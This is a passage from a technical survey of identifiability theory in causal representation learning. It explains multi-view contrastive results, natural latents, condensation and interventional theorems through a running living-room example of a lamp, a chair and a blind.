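The latents need not be independent. People may set the lamp to suit the chair's position, and the lamp and the blind may depend on each other. This theorem identifies the latents that stay the same, whereas the auxiliary-variable theorems require latents whose distributions change.

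### How matching encodings isolates content

The learner trains an encoder g, which turns a picture into n numbers between 0 and 1. Here n is the number of content latents, which the theorem assumes is known. The encoder minimises

E‖g(X1) − g(X2)‖² − H(g(X1)).

The first term is small when the two pictures of a day have similar encodings. H is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. For numbers between 0 and 1, its maximum is zero, which only the uniform distribution reaches.

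Both terms can be zero at once, because Darmois's construction turns the content into uniform variables that both pictures determine. Every optimal encoder must therefore give exactly the same output for both pictures, and that output must be uniformly distributed.

Requiring the two views' encodings to match exactly removes the style. Suppose the encoding changed with the lamp at some combination of settings. Since the encoder and f are smooth, it would also change with the lamp at all nearby settings. The lamp sometimes moves between such settings from one view to the other, so the two encodings would sometimes differ, which exact matching rules out. The encoding must therefore depend only on the content.

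The entropy term prevents the encoder from losing content. A constant encoding would match perfectly, but its differential entropy is minus infinity. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use an existing result to show that a smooth function must be invertible if it turns the content's density into a uniform one.

The following example, which is not in the paper, shows why the theorem requires smoothness. Suppose the chair's position c is uniform between 0 and 1 along the wall, and the encoder outputs |2c − 1|, twice the chair's distance from the middle. This output is also uniform and matches across the two pictures, but it gives the left and right ends of the wall the same value. The theorem excludes this encoder because its graph has a sharp corner at the middle. A smooth version would have to flatten out there, which would make values near zero too common for a uniform distribution. But a network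 of rectified linear units can compute the sharp version, so the guarantee does not automatically cover every encoder that people use.

An encoder that is invertible by design cannot discard information, so matching n of its coordinates is enough. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove a version for generative models fitted to pairs of pictures. They favour the version with the entropy term because it is closest to contrastive learning, which pulls the encodings of paired pictures together and pushes those of unrelated pictures apart. With very many unrelated pictures, a standard contrastive loss approximates the objective above.

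### Tests on simulated data and rendered objects

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated data with five content and five style latents. The learned encoding accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the content in every setting. It accounted for about 7% of the variation in the style when all the latents were independent, but for 80% when the style depended on the content. The higher figure is consistent with the method working because, as Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, anyone who knows the content can predict a style latent that depends strongly on it.

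The main experiment used Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, such as a teapot and a hare, whose positions, rotations and colours are known. When the researchers changed the latents directly and rendered a second picture, the encoding always identified the kind of object, with a score of 1.00. When they altered the finished picture instead, the score was 0.42 with colour distortion alone, 0.14 with small crops alone (about what guessing among seven kinds would give), and 1.00 with both.

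The object's kind is content in all of these settings, so by the theorem the encoding should always contain it. When small crops were the only alteration, the encoding instead captured the background colour perfectly, which both copies also share. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the mismatch. Altering a picture can add variation that the original latents do not describe, and it can change several latents in a correlated way. The theorem also assumes continuous latents, but the object's kind is discrete.

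The size of the encoding matters too. In the simulations, an encoder with too few coordinates learned a mixture of part of the content, and one with too many used the extra coordinates for style, because this raised the entropy.

### Content as the largest redund

Because f is invertible, each picture determines the content, so the content is an exact redund. It is also the largest redund, or Gács–Körner common part, because the argument about matching encodings shows that a quantity cannot depend on the style if it has the same value when computed from either picture alone. Matching the two pictures' encodings makes the shared encoding a redund, and maximising its entropy makes it the largest one.

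For continuous latents, the second step works only because the encoding has a limited range. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, note that differential entropy depends on the units. Doubling a variable adds one bit to its differential entropy, so a learner could raise the entropy without limit by scaling up the encoding. Keeping the encoding between 0 and 1 prevents this.

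Content is not always a mediator. Once C is known, the only further information in X1 is S1 and the only further information in X2 is S2, so

I(X1; X2 | C) = I(S1; S2 | C).

Content therefore mediates exactly when the styles are independent given the content, and it is then a natural latent.

The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues does not require this independence, and their simulations violate it. In three of the four settings, each style latent had a 25% chance of keeping exactly its old value. An exact match between continuous values carries infinitely many bits, so the content's mediation error was infinite, but the encoder still recovered the content.

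### Styles that agree nine times in ten

A binary example shows how much the two kinds of theorem can differ. It follows from the definitions and does not come from a published source. Suppose the chair is equally likely to be by the window or by the door, and stays there all day. The lamp is equally likely to be on or off in each picture, and its state is the same in both on 90% of days. The chair's position gives no information about the lamp.

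The morning and evening pictures share 1.53 bits of information. One bit is the chair's position, and the other 0.53 bits come from the lamp. A redund cannot depend on the lamp, because every combination of morning and evening lamp states occurs with either position of the chair. The chair's position is therefore the largest redund. But someone who knows the chair's position can still learn 0.53 bits about the evening picture from the morning one, so the position is not a mediator. An exact natural latent must be both the largest redund and a mediator, so this example has no exact natural latent.

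If we add the morning lamp state to the latent, the pair is an exact mediator, because the morning picture contains nothing else. But it is not a redund, since the evening picture leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the lamp was on in the morning. The table shows how the two errors depend on how often the lamp states agree.

| Probability that the lamp states agree | Largest redund | Mediation error of the chair alone (bits) | Redundancy error of chair and morning lamp (bits) |
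|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Chair | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | Chair | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 0.99 | Chair | 0.919 | 0.081 |
| 1 | Chair and lamp | 1 | 0 |

When the agreement is 0.5, the chair alone is an exact natural latent, and when it is 1, the pair is. At 0.99 the pair is a fairly good approximate natural latent, although the largest redund is still only the chair. The worst case is an agreement of about 0.89, where both candidates have an error of half a bit.

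Matching the views' encodings while maximizing their entropy finds the chair at every level of agreement between the lamp states below 1. If the lamp states always agree, this violates the theorem's assumption that every style latent sometimes changes, and the lamp becomes content. With continuous latents, the learner would then recover the chair and the lamp as one block and could mix them within it.

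Modellers can still partly agree when there is no natural latent. Since the chair's position is a redund, any mediator Bob uses determines it. Bob's latent must also contain at least 0.87 bits about the lamp, by Wyner's measure, but different mediators can contain different information about it. For example, Bob might use the lamp's morning state, its evening state, or a hidden habit that influences both.

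### Many views with different overlaps

With more than two views, each may depend on only some of the latents. Yao and colleagues give the example of a patient's X-ray, MRI scan and blood test, none of which gives a complete picture of the patient's health. In their model, each view is a smooth invertible function of its own subset of latents, and this mixing function may differ between views. The latents may influence one another, but their joint density must be positive almost everywhere.

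The content of a group of two or more views is the set of latents that appear in every view in the group. Yao and colleagues prove that matching the views' encodings and maximising their entropy identifies the content of every such group as a block.

Suppose three cameras photograph the living room at the same moment. The first shows the lamp and the chair, the second the lamp and the blind, and the third the chair and the blind. Each pair of cameras shares only one object, so each content block contains a single latent. Together, the three pairs give component-wise identifiability without using an auxiliary variable or assuming that the latents are independent.

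Training a separate set of encoders for each group of views would become impractical, since ten views form 1,013 groups of two or more. Yao and colleagues therefore train one encoder per view and, for each group, a set of switches that select the coordinates its views share. Training must match the selected coordinates across the group's views while switching on as many as possible, so the size of each block does not have to be specified in advance.

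The entropy term favours encodings that are uniform on a cube, which have independent coordinates, but the true latents may be dependent. Yao and colleagues solve this by applying a further learned function to the encoding and maximising the entropy of the result. This still forces the encoder to keep all the information, but allows the encoding to have dependent coordinates.

### Intersections and remainders

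Overlapping blocks can separate latents further. The main example of Yao and colleagues has six latents and four views, each of which lacks one latent. Views 1 and 2 share latents 1, 2, 3 and 5, and views 1 and 3 share latents 1, 2, 3 and 4. The intersection of these blocks is latents 1, 2 and 3, which are also the latents that all three views share. Yao and colleagues prove that the intersection of any two identified blocks is identifiable.

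Karakasis and Saad describe a similar rule for redunds of discrete variables. To find the largest redund over several observables, one can find it for the first two, then for that result and the third observable, and so on.

Removing one block from another is harder. Suppose we have only the first two cameras and have identified the lamp, which they share. The first camera's remaining latent is the chair, but a learned coordinate for the remainder might mix it with the lamp. Yao and colleagues state that the remainder is identifiable if it is independent of the shared part. When only one latent remains, the learned coordinate must always rise or always fall with the chair's position at any fixed lamp setting. If its distribution is also the same at every lamp setting, it must be the same function of the chair's position at every setting, so it doesn't mix in the lamp.

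With two or more remaining latents, independence alone does not seem to be enough. The example below comes from the definitions, not from a published source. Suppose one camera shows the lamp, the chair and the blind, another shows only the lamp, and all three latents are independent standard normal variables. As in the weekday and weekend example with three latents, a rival model can rotate the chair and the blind by an angle that depends smoothly on the lamp. The data stay the same, but the new pair also depends on the lamp.

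In simulations, Yao and colleagues recovered the content of different groups of views almost perfectly, and their encodings contained almost nothing about independent styles. Results on pictures matched the theory less closely. On two data sets, their method scored 0.42 and 0.30 on a measure of how well each coordinate isolates one latent, where 1 is perfect, while an earlier method that reconstructs the pictures scored 0.11 and 0.09. In another test, one training run on two pictures and a caption reproduced the results of two earlier studies, one on picture pairs and one on captioned pictures.

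### Groups of observables that share no latents

Observables that share no latents can also help to identify each other's latents. *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables* (Morioka and Hyvärinen, 2024) considers groups of observables where each group depends on its own latents, but latents in different groups may influence one another. Its examples include measurements of a cell's DNA, RNA and proteins.

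In the living-room example, a second camera might photograph the kitchen. Neither camera shows anything in the other room, but people who brighten one room may tend to brighten the other. The model assumes that dependence between the rooms comes from pairs of latents. With invertible mixing functions, the log density of the two pictures is

log p(x1, x2) = a1(x1) + a2(x2) + Σ λ_ij φ(s_i, t_j),

where s_i are the living-room latents, t_j are the kitchen latents and λ_ij combines the strengths of influence between each pair. For simplicity, this form treats influence in both directions as one term. The functions a1 and a2 contain everything that concerns only one room, including how its mixing function stretches space. Differentiating once with respect to a living-room pixel and once with respect to a kitchen pixel removes both functions, much as comparing two values of an auxiliary variable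 removes the mixing function's contribution.

Morioka and Hyvärinen prove that the data then determine each group's latents up to order and an invertible function of each one. The result requires every latent to have a link to another group, and the patterns of links to be sufficiently different. It also requires the function φ to be asymmetric and complex enough, which excludes linear Gaussian influences.

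The rooms are dependent, but every combination of their values is possible, so they have no exact natural latent, as with the picture and its type of day. There is also no content for Yao and colleagues' theorem to identify, but every latent is still identifiable from the dependence between the rooms.

### Condensation and the cost of answering questions

A natural latent represents everything the observables share as a single variable. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation instead allows a separate latent Y_A for every subset A of the observables, where Y_A contributes to exactly the observables in A. The only rule is that the latents contributing to an observable must together determine it.

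Kirchner (2026) gives a small example in *Elementary Condensation*. A fair coin selects a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" for animals, or "hammer" or "saw" for tools, with equal probability. The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word.

The score measures how much someone must read to answer a question about a set B of observables. They read every latent that contributes to at least one member of B. If they know the latents that serve larger sets, they need only the remaining information in each one, so the score is

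score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all Y_A′ with A′ strictly larger than A and containing it),

where the sum runs over every A that overlaps B. The score can never be less than H(B), the joint entropy of the observables in B, because the latents that one reads determine them. The table compares three ways to store the words.

| Question | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Each word stored separately | Topic stored for all three words | Topic stored only for words 2 and 3 |
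|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Storing the words separately repeats the topic in each one. In the last column, word 1 has to contain its own copy of the topic, so answering a question about word 1 and another word takes an extra bit. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and Relevance*, contrasts condensation with compression. Compression makes the total size as small as possible but may mix all the information together, whereas condensation sorts the information so that a small part of it answers a typical question.

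### When every score is as low as possible

A condensation is perfect if its score equals the entropy of the answer for every question. Write Y_B* for all the latents that one reads to answer a question about B. Since they determine the observables in B, the excess cost has two parts:

score(B) − H(B) = [score(B) − H(Y_B*)] + H(Y_B* | observables in B).

Neither part can be negative, so a condensation is perfect only if both are zero for every B. The last term is zero for every question exactly when each observable determines every latent that contributes to it, which is a redundancy condition. In Kirchner's example, any one of the words reveals the topic.

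The term in brackets is zero when all dependence between latents comes through the latents shared by larger sets of observables. With two observables, X1 and X2, this requires Y_1 and Y_2 to be independent given Y_12. Y_12 then mediates between X1 and X2, because X1 is a function of Y_1 and Y_12, and X2 is a function of Y_2 and Y_12. Y_12 is also a redund, so it is a natural latent.

The converse also holds. Given a natural latent N over any number of observables, let N be the latent shared by all of them, let each observable X_i be its own single-observable latent, and let the other latents be constant. Since each X_i determines N, answering a question about X_i takes H(N) + H(X_i | N) = H(X_i) bits. Mediation ensures that answering a question about several observables also takes no more bits than the entropy of the answer. A perfect condensation of two observables therefore exists if and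 only if an exact natural latent does.

With three or more observables, condensation covers more cases. If the lamp, chair and blind are discrete and independent, the three cameras have a perfect condensation, with one latent for each pair of cameras. They have no exact natural latent over all three, because no information is visible to every camera and a constant does not mediate between them. The three latents together mediate between the cameras, and any two cameras reveal all three latents, although no single camera does.

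### Why two perfect condensations agree

Suppose Alice and Bob have perfect condensations Y and Y′ of the same observables. For a set A, let Y_⊇A be everything stored in Alice's model for sets that contain A, including A itself, and let Y′_⊇A be the same collection in Bob's. The agreement theorem states that Y_⊇A and Y′_⊇A determine each other.

The theorem follows from repeated use of the result that a mediator determines every redund:

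1. Let A contain X1 and X2. Alice's collection Y_⊇A is a redund over them, because each observable determines all the latents that contribute to it.
2. In Bob's model, X1 and X2 are independent given Y′_⊇A, which contains every latent that contributes to both. Bob's collection is therefore a mediator, and it determines Alice's.
3. To add X3 to A, note that Alice's new, smaller collection is a function of X3 and also of Bob's collection for X1 and X2. These two are independent given Bob's collection for all three observables, so that collection determines Alice's. The same step works for each further observable.
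4. Exchanging Alice and Bob gives the other direction.

The agreement of two natural latents is a special case. If N and N′ are both natural over the same observables, each gives a perfect condensation by the construction above. No set of observables is larger than the full set, so the collections for the full set are just N and N′, and each determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee is stronger in one respect, because it only requires Bob's latent to be a mediator. The derivation above suggests a similar one-sided result for condensation. Steps 1 to 3 use only the redundancy condition for Alice's latents and the independence condition for Bob's, so if Alice's condensation is perfect and Bob's meets just the independence condition, her collections are functions of his.

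Two people can agree about a collection of latents but disagree about the single latents in it. In Kirchner's example, Alice might record the first word's extra bit as "cat or hammer" against "dog or saw", while Bob might record it as "cat or saw" against "dog or hammer". Both choices give perfect scores, but neither bit determines the other unless one also knows the topic.

Perfect condensations are rare for the same reason as exact natural latents. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) therefore defines an almost perfect condensation, which has a limited number of latents and allows small errors in the independence condition. Each latent need only be nearly determined by a large enough group of the observables it serves. In one example, there are several dice of unknown bias, and each observable is the sum of rolls of two of them. A single sum reveals little about either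 die, but enough sums reveal the biases.

If the latents within each model are tied to sufficiently different sets of observables, the latents in one model correspond approximately one to one with those in the other. Without this separation, each latent in one model is nearly determined by a small group of latents in the other. Eisenstat gives the example of a picture of a tree, where one latent is the tree's overall position and another is the shape of a branch. One cannot judge the overall shape well without looking at the branch, so the two latents may be too close in scale for a one-to-one match. Eisenstat also wants examples less artificial than the dice.

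### Where content blocks and condensation coincide

This comparison of condensation with the theorem of Yao and colleagues comes from the definitions and is not a published result. Let Y_A contain the latents that appear in exactly the views in A. The content of the views in A is the collection Y_⊇A, which contains the latents that appear in all of those views and possibly in others. Two perfect condensations agree on these same collections. In both theories, separating Y_A from the latents that also appear in views outside A requires an extra condition.

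The theories differ in how the latents may depend on each other. Yao and colleagues allow any dependence that leaves the joint density positive, but a perfect condensation requires latents for larger sets to account for all the dependence. In the example where the lamp states agree on 90% of days, suppose we store the chair for both pictures and each lamp state separately. Answering a question about both pictures then takes 0.53 bits too many. Storing the morning lamp state for both pictures as well removes this excess, but answering a question about the evening picture alone then takes 0.47 bits too many. These two excesses are the mediation and redundancy errors in the earlier table.

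Their assumptions about the data differ too. Yao and colleagues assume that the views are smooth invertible functions of continuous latents, and prove that a particular training objective recovers the shared latents. Condensation does not require true latents or smooth mixing functions, and its main theorems concern discrete variables, for which entropy measures how much space they take to store. But Kirchner notes that the original paper gives no algorithm for finding a good condensation.

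Neither theory separates latents that appear in exactly the same views. In the example with six latents and four views, latents 1 and 2 appear in every view, so no intersection of content blocks separates them, and a condensation stores them together as a single latent.

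## Interventions on the latents

A modeller may be able to separate two latents that appear in exactly the same views if something changes one without directly changing the other, as when a timer takes control of the lamp. Such a change is called an intervention, and it produces a new distribution of pictures to compare with the ordinary one.

### Latents that influence one another

Suppose people dim the lamp when they open the blind. Let B be the blind's opening and L the lamp's setting, both measured from their averages, with

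L = U − B.

B and U are independent standard normal variables, and U covers everything else that affects the lamp. In a causal graph of the room, an arrow runs from B to L, so B is a parent of L.

When the true latents are independent, a modeller can reject any candidates that are dependent. Here the true latents, B and L, are dependent, so this test would reject them and accept B and U, which are independent and also determine the picture. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* calls B and U a "spurious ICA solution", because they replace the causal latents with the independent noise behind them. The modeller could not recover even B and U from ordinary pictures, since Darmois's construction and the rotations give many other independent pairs.

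The direction of the arrow between B and L is also hard to identify. If both variables were observed, a single intervention on either one would reveal it. One intervention is not enough when they are latent, because the unknown mixing function allows more alternative models to fit the data.

### Kinds of intervention

The joint density of the latents is a product of causal mechanisms, one for each latent, which give its distribution for each setting of its parents:

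p(b, l) = p(b) p(l | b).

An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the other mechanisms and the mixing function unchanged. A perfect intervention removes the parents' influence on the latent. For example, a timer that sets the lamp at random replaces p(l | b) with some q(l). A "do" intervention is a perfect intervention that fixes the latent at a single value, as when someone tapes the dimmer in place.

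A soft intervention changes the mechanism but may keep the parents' influence. For example, a new tenant might dim the lamp only half as much when the blind opens. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that soft interventions are common in genomics, for instance in RNA interference. Interventions also differ in how many mechanisms they change. The timer has a single target, but a cleaner who resets both the lamp and the blind makes a multi-target intervention.

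### How an intervention exposes one latent

*Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the modeller knows the causal graph and the target of each intervention, but not the mechanisms or the mixing function. It proves that ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each latent determine every latent up to an invertible function. A proof for the blind and the lamp takes four steps. Suppose a rival model with the same graph and targets has latents B* and L*, and the pair (B*, L*) is a smooth invertible function of the pair (B, L).

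1. Someone starts setting the blind with variance 4 instead of 1. The lamp's mechanism p(l | b) is the same in both data sets, so it cancels from the log density ratio, as does the mixing function's stretching of space. What remains is (3/8)b² − log 2, a function of the blind alone.
2. In the rival model, the same ratio must be a function of B* alone. If B stays fixed while L changes, the ratio stays fixed, so B* must too. B* therefore depends only on the blind.
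3. A timer now sets the lamp, with variance 4. The log ratio to ordinary data is (l + b)²/2 − l²/8 − log 2. This ratio includes the blind, because the lamp's old mechanism did, so it does not isolate the lamp.
4. The timer also makes L independent of B, so L* must be independent of B* in the timer's data. For any fixed blind setting, L* always rises or always falls with L, since the map is invertible. Both L and L* have the same distribution at every blind setting, so each percentile of L corresponds to the same value of L* whatever the blind is doing. L* therefore depends only on the lamp.

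Step 2 requires the ratio to vary with the blind. Liang and colleagues call this condition "interventional discrepancy" and require the derivative of the log ratio with respect to the target to be non-zero almost everywhere. Here the derivative is (3/4)b, which is zero only at b = 0, so the condition holds. They construct a case that violates it, with two independent latents whose densities are flat and equal on a small square in every data set. A rival can then mix the latents within that square, as in the counterexample of Ghosh and colleagues.

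If a second timer sets the lamp with variance 1, the log ratio between the two timers' data is (3/8)l² − log 2, which no longer depends on the blind. *Nonparametric Identifiability* uses such pairs of perfect interventions to identify any number of latents without knowing the graph. For just two latents, it shows that ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each are enough, unless the mechanisms are finely tuned to one another. It also proves that the strengths of causal influence between the latents are the same in all equivalent solutions.

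That result for pairs requires the modeller to know which data sets share a target. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement when data without interventions are also available. Its method uses the score, which is the gradient of the log density. A single intervention changes the score only in the coordinates of its target and the target's parents. The scores under two perfect interventions on the same latent differ only in that latent's coordinate. The algorithm therefore searches for the encoder that makes these score differences non-zero in as few coordinates as possible.

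### Why every latent needs an intervention

Suppose the data include interventions on the blind but none on the lamp. A rival can then replace the lamp with

L* = L + B/2 = U − B/2.

The blind still influences L*, though less strongly. Changing how the blind is set doesn't change the mechanism for L*, so the rival produces the same pictures in every data set. Liang and colleagues prove in general that perfect interventions on all but one latent are not enough if the remaining latent has a parent. Since they assume a known graph, the result also applies to the harder problem where the graph is unknown.

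Data from the timer rule out this rival. When the timer makes L independent of B, L* has a covariance of 1/2 with B, so the timer would not be a perfect intervention on L*.

Independent latents need one intervention fewer. If people ignored the blind when they set the lamp, L + B/2 would correlate with the blind even in ordinary pictures, so the modeller could reject it. Liang and colleagues prove that d − 1 interventions are enough for d independent latents. With only d − 2, two latents keep the same distribution throughout, and a rival model can mix them by the rotation construction. For two latents, one intervention plus ordinary data makes two data sets, whereas the general auxiliary-variable theorem requires five. Fewer are needed here because the modeller knows that only one latent's distribution changes.

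Soft interventions rule out fewer rival models than perfect ones do. Under the new tenant, L = U − B/2, so the rival L* is U. In the rival model, the tenant's behaviour is a perfect intervention, and a modeller who allows both perfect and soft interventions cannot reject it. The modeller can still tell that the blind influences the lamp. If the rival used L + B, the arrow from the blind to the lamp would disappear from the ordinary data, but the tenant's data would then contain an arrow from B to U + B/2, and these theorems do not allow an intervention to add a parent.

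Even this conclusion fails if the tenant changes only the variance of U, because L + B is then independent of the blind in both data sets. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) call this a pure noise intervention and exclude it from their theorem about soft interventions.

Nonlinear influences can reduce the mixing. Suppose readers pull the chair towards the lamp when the light is dim, so that the graph is a chain from blind to lamp to chair. If a rival representation mixed the blind into the lamp variable, the chair would depend on both that variable and the blind, which would add an arrow from blind to chair. A latent can therefore stay mixed only with parents that also directly influence all of its children, which Varici and colleagues call surrounding parents. The learned lamp variable cannot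 include the blind, because the blind has no direct effect on the chair, but the learned chair variable may include the lamp, because the chair has no children. This argument fails in a linear model, where a suitable mixture can also remove a real arrow.

### What different assumptions achieve

Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that one perfect intervention per latent is enough for identifiability when the mixing is linear and the latents are linear Gaussian. Buchholz and colleagues extended the result to general nonlinear mixing. With Gaussian latents, the log ratio of the densities of any two data sets is a quadratic function of the latents, and they show that this quadratic structure determines the mixing function up to a linear map.

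*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) instead restricts the mixing function to polynomials and makes almost no assumptions about the latents' distribution. If the true and learned mixing functions are polynomials of the same degree, the learned latents must be linear functions of the true ones, apart from a shift. With one latent and quadratic functions, for example, the learned latent and its square must both be at most quadratic in the true latent, so the learned latent can contain no squared term. If someone then tapes the dimmer in place, the learner can require one coordinate to stay constant across all the resulting pictures. The blind and the chair still vary freely, so this coordinate cannot depend on them and must represent the lamp.

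This argument does not extend to arbitrary smooth mixing. If the dimmer is taped at l₀, the coordinate (L − l₀)eᴮ is zero in every picture taken with the tape on, but in the other pictures it depends on the blind. Ahuja and colleagues show that taping the dimmer at enough different values approximately recovers the lamp.

The table compares these results. "Any smooth" means any smooth invertible function. It leaves out technical conditions, such as interventional discrepancy.

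| Source | Mixing function | Latents | Interventions | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear Gaussian | One perfect per latent | Order and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Almost any distribution | One "do" per latent | Order, scale and shift |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Any smooth | Linear Gaussian | One perfect per latent | Order and scale |
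| Buchholz and colleagues | Any smooth | Linear Gaussian | One soft per latent, not pure noise | A linear map, though the data show which latents influence which, directly or indirectly |
| Liang and colleagues | Any smooth | Any, with a known graph | One perfect per latent, with known targets | An invertible function of each latent |
| *Nonparametric Identifiability* | Any smooth | Any | Two perfect per latent, in known pairs | Order and an invertible function of each latent |
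| Varici and colleagues | Any smooth | Any | Two perfect per latent, in unknown pairs | Order and an invertible function of each latent |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Sufficiently nonlinear | One soft per latent | Order, scale and linear mixing with surrounding parents |
| Ng and colleagues | Any smooth | Nonlinear, with additive Gaussian noise | Many, soft or perfect, with any targets | Order and mixing with surrounding parents |

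Ng and colleagues make the weakest assumptions about the interventions, which may be soft, may have several targets and need no labels. They recover the direction of the arrows from third derivatives of the log density. If a latent has no children and its noise is Gaussian and additive, the log density is quadratic in that latent with a constant leading coefficient, so any third derivative taken at least twice with respect to that latent is zero. This helps the modeller find the childless latents and then work backwards through the graph.

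The price is a larger number of data sets. For n latents, they require at least

3n + 3e + t − 2s + 1

environments, where s is the number of latents without children. In a second graph, which links any two latents that are still dependent given all the others, e is the number of links and t the number of triangles. For the chain from blind to lamp to chair, this comes to 9 + 6 + 0 − 2 + 1 = 14. If the blind and the chair both influenced the lamp instead, the number would be 18. The mechanisms must also change in sufficiently different ways, and they cannot all be linear.

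### Pictures before and after an intervention

The data sets so far have contained pictures from unrelated days. A photographer could instead take a picture, change the lamp and immediately take another. Brehmer and colleagues proved in 2022 that such pairs identify the latents up to their order and an invertible function of each, even if the modeller does not know which latent the intervention changed. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, point out that this result requires interventions on each latent individually.

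Paired data restore redundancy, but what is redundant depends on the intervention target. This analysis follows from the definitions and is not a published result. Suppose the timer sets the lamp at random for the second picture. The blind is then content and the lamp is style, and the two lamp settings are independent given the blind, so B is a natural latent over the two pictures.

Suppose instead that someone resets the blind, and the lamp responds while U stays the same. If the blind moves from 0.2 to 1.0 when U is 0.7, the lamp moves from 0.5 to −0.3. Both latents change, but their sum is 0.7 in each picture. The natural latent over this pair of pictures is U, the noise variable from the spurious solution.

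A latent that nobody intervened on is therefore redundant across the pair only if it is not downstream of the target. The lamp is not a natural latent over either kind of pair. To recover it, the modeller also needs to know that the timer makes the lamp independent of the blind, as in step 4 above. If the data contain both kinds of pair without labels, no variable keeps its value in every pair, so only a constant is a redund over all of them. The theorem of Brehmer and colleagues still applies to such data.

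Paired data are harder to collect than separate data sets, and Buchholz and colleagues consider them unrealistic in many practical settings.

### Interventions on groups of latents

Changing one latent at a time is often impossible, so Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh allow interventions on arbitrary groups of latents. They use the set of possible interventions to determine how much of the causal model can be identified from the paired data. The identifiable model may be an abstraction, which is a coarser causal model of the same system.

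The chain from blind to lamp to chair shows how this can happen. This example is derived from the definitions rather than taken from their paper. Suppose the chair is motorised, and a single button sets both the lamp and the chair at random. Someone can also reset only the blind, and the modeller knows which intervention produced each pair.

When someone presses the button, only the blind keeps its value, so these pairs identify the blind. They don't distinguish the lamp from the chair. A rival model could use the sum and difference of the lamp and chair settings as its latents, with the button randomizing those instead, and it might also have a different arrow between them. The most detailed model these data could support has two variables, with an arrow from the blind to a block that contains both the lamp and the chair. This model can predict how opening the blind affects the block as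 a whole, but not where people would put the chair if someone set the lamp alone.

Even the recovered block may still depend on the blind. If the button always draws independent standard normal settings for the lamp and the chair, rotating the pair by an angle that depends on the blind gives a rival representation in which the rotated pair is still independent of the blind when the button is pressed. Several versions of the button, each with its own distribution of settings, can prevent this. Liang and colleagues prove that three sufficiently different perfect interventions on a block of two latents are enough, given a known graph and a perfect intervention on the remaining latent. Comparing the three versions gives two log density ratios that depend on the lamp and the chair but not on the blind. The block in any rival representation must reproduce both ratios, so it cannot depend on the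 blind either.

A different extra intervention, setting the chair alone at random, would split the block. The blind and the lamp keep their values in the resulting pairs, so the learned lamp variable can depend only on those two. The button makes the lamp independent of the blind, so by the percentile argument in step 4, the learned lamp variable doesn't depend on the blind. By the same argument, the learned chair variable depends only on the chair, because setting the chair alone at random makes it independent of the other two latents. The modeller therefore recovers all three latents, even though nobody changed the lamp by itself.

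*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) studies coarse models whose latents are factors that summarise how the observable, detailed variables influence one another. If the underlying model is known, the factors alone form a valid causal abstraction of the detailed variables. If it is unknown, the factors can still be identifiable up to simple reparameterisations. The paper uses Boolean matrix factorisation, which writes a table of yes-or-no entries as a product of two smaller tables. Under further assumptions, the causal model over the factors is also identifiable.

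### What stays the same across data sets

Yao and colleagues derive many of these theorems from a single invariance principle. When some property of certain latents is known to be the same in two or more data sets, the learner looks for an encoding that has this property and keeps all the information in those latents. They prove that such an encoding identifies the latents as a block, and they show that 30 earlier results are special cases of this theorem.

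The property differs from one kind of data to another:

- In paired views, the shared latents have the same values.
- After an intervention on one latent, every latent that is not downstream of it has the same distribution.
- After the same intervention, the score has the same coordinates except for those of the target and its parents.
- In time series, the latents that nobody changed have the same distribution given the previous moment.

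The principle does not cover proofs that use auxiliary variables, which rely on how the latents' distributions change. It also implies little about latents outside the invariant blocks. Yao and colleagues prove that these latents are not identifiable in general.

The principle does not require the change to be an intervention. To test this, Yao and colleagues simulated a chain of three latents and replaced the middle one with an unrelated random variable, while the third still depended on the old value. In the living room, this would mean changing the lamp while the chair stayed where the old setting had put it. They call the change a "nintervention" because it makes no causal sense but leaves the distributions of the other two latents unchanged. The learned block accounted for 86% and 87% of the variation in those two latents, but only 7% in the middle one.

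Only the first kind of invariance is redundancy. An ordinary picture and one from the timer's data, taken on unrelated days, have zero mutual information, even though the blind has the same distribution in both data sets. Only a constant is therefore a redund of the two pictures, and it is also an exact natural latent. Since the blind is not a redund, the theorem that a mediator determines every redund does not imply that a mediator determines the blind.

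The theorem of Yao and colleagues also assumes that any smooth encoding that depends on another latent breaks the invariance. This assumption is much stronger when the invariance is of distributions than when it is of values. In the earlier weekday and weekend example, where only the blind's variance changes, a rival encoding can rotate the lamp and the chair by an angle that depends on the blind. The rotated pair passes the equal-distribution test, so the assumption fails. In paired pictures where only the blind changes, the rotated pair would take different values before and after, so the learner would reject it. This comparison comes from the definitions and is not a published result.

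With enough pictures, a modeller can estimate each data set's distribution from that data set alone, so any feature that both distributions share is an approximate redund over the two data sets. But the mixing function is not a redund over them, because neither data set alone determines it. In the blind and lamp example, the modeller learns which pictures have the same blind setting only from the ratio between the two distributions, which requires both data sets.

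## Approximation, finite data and tests on real systems

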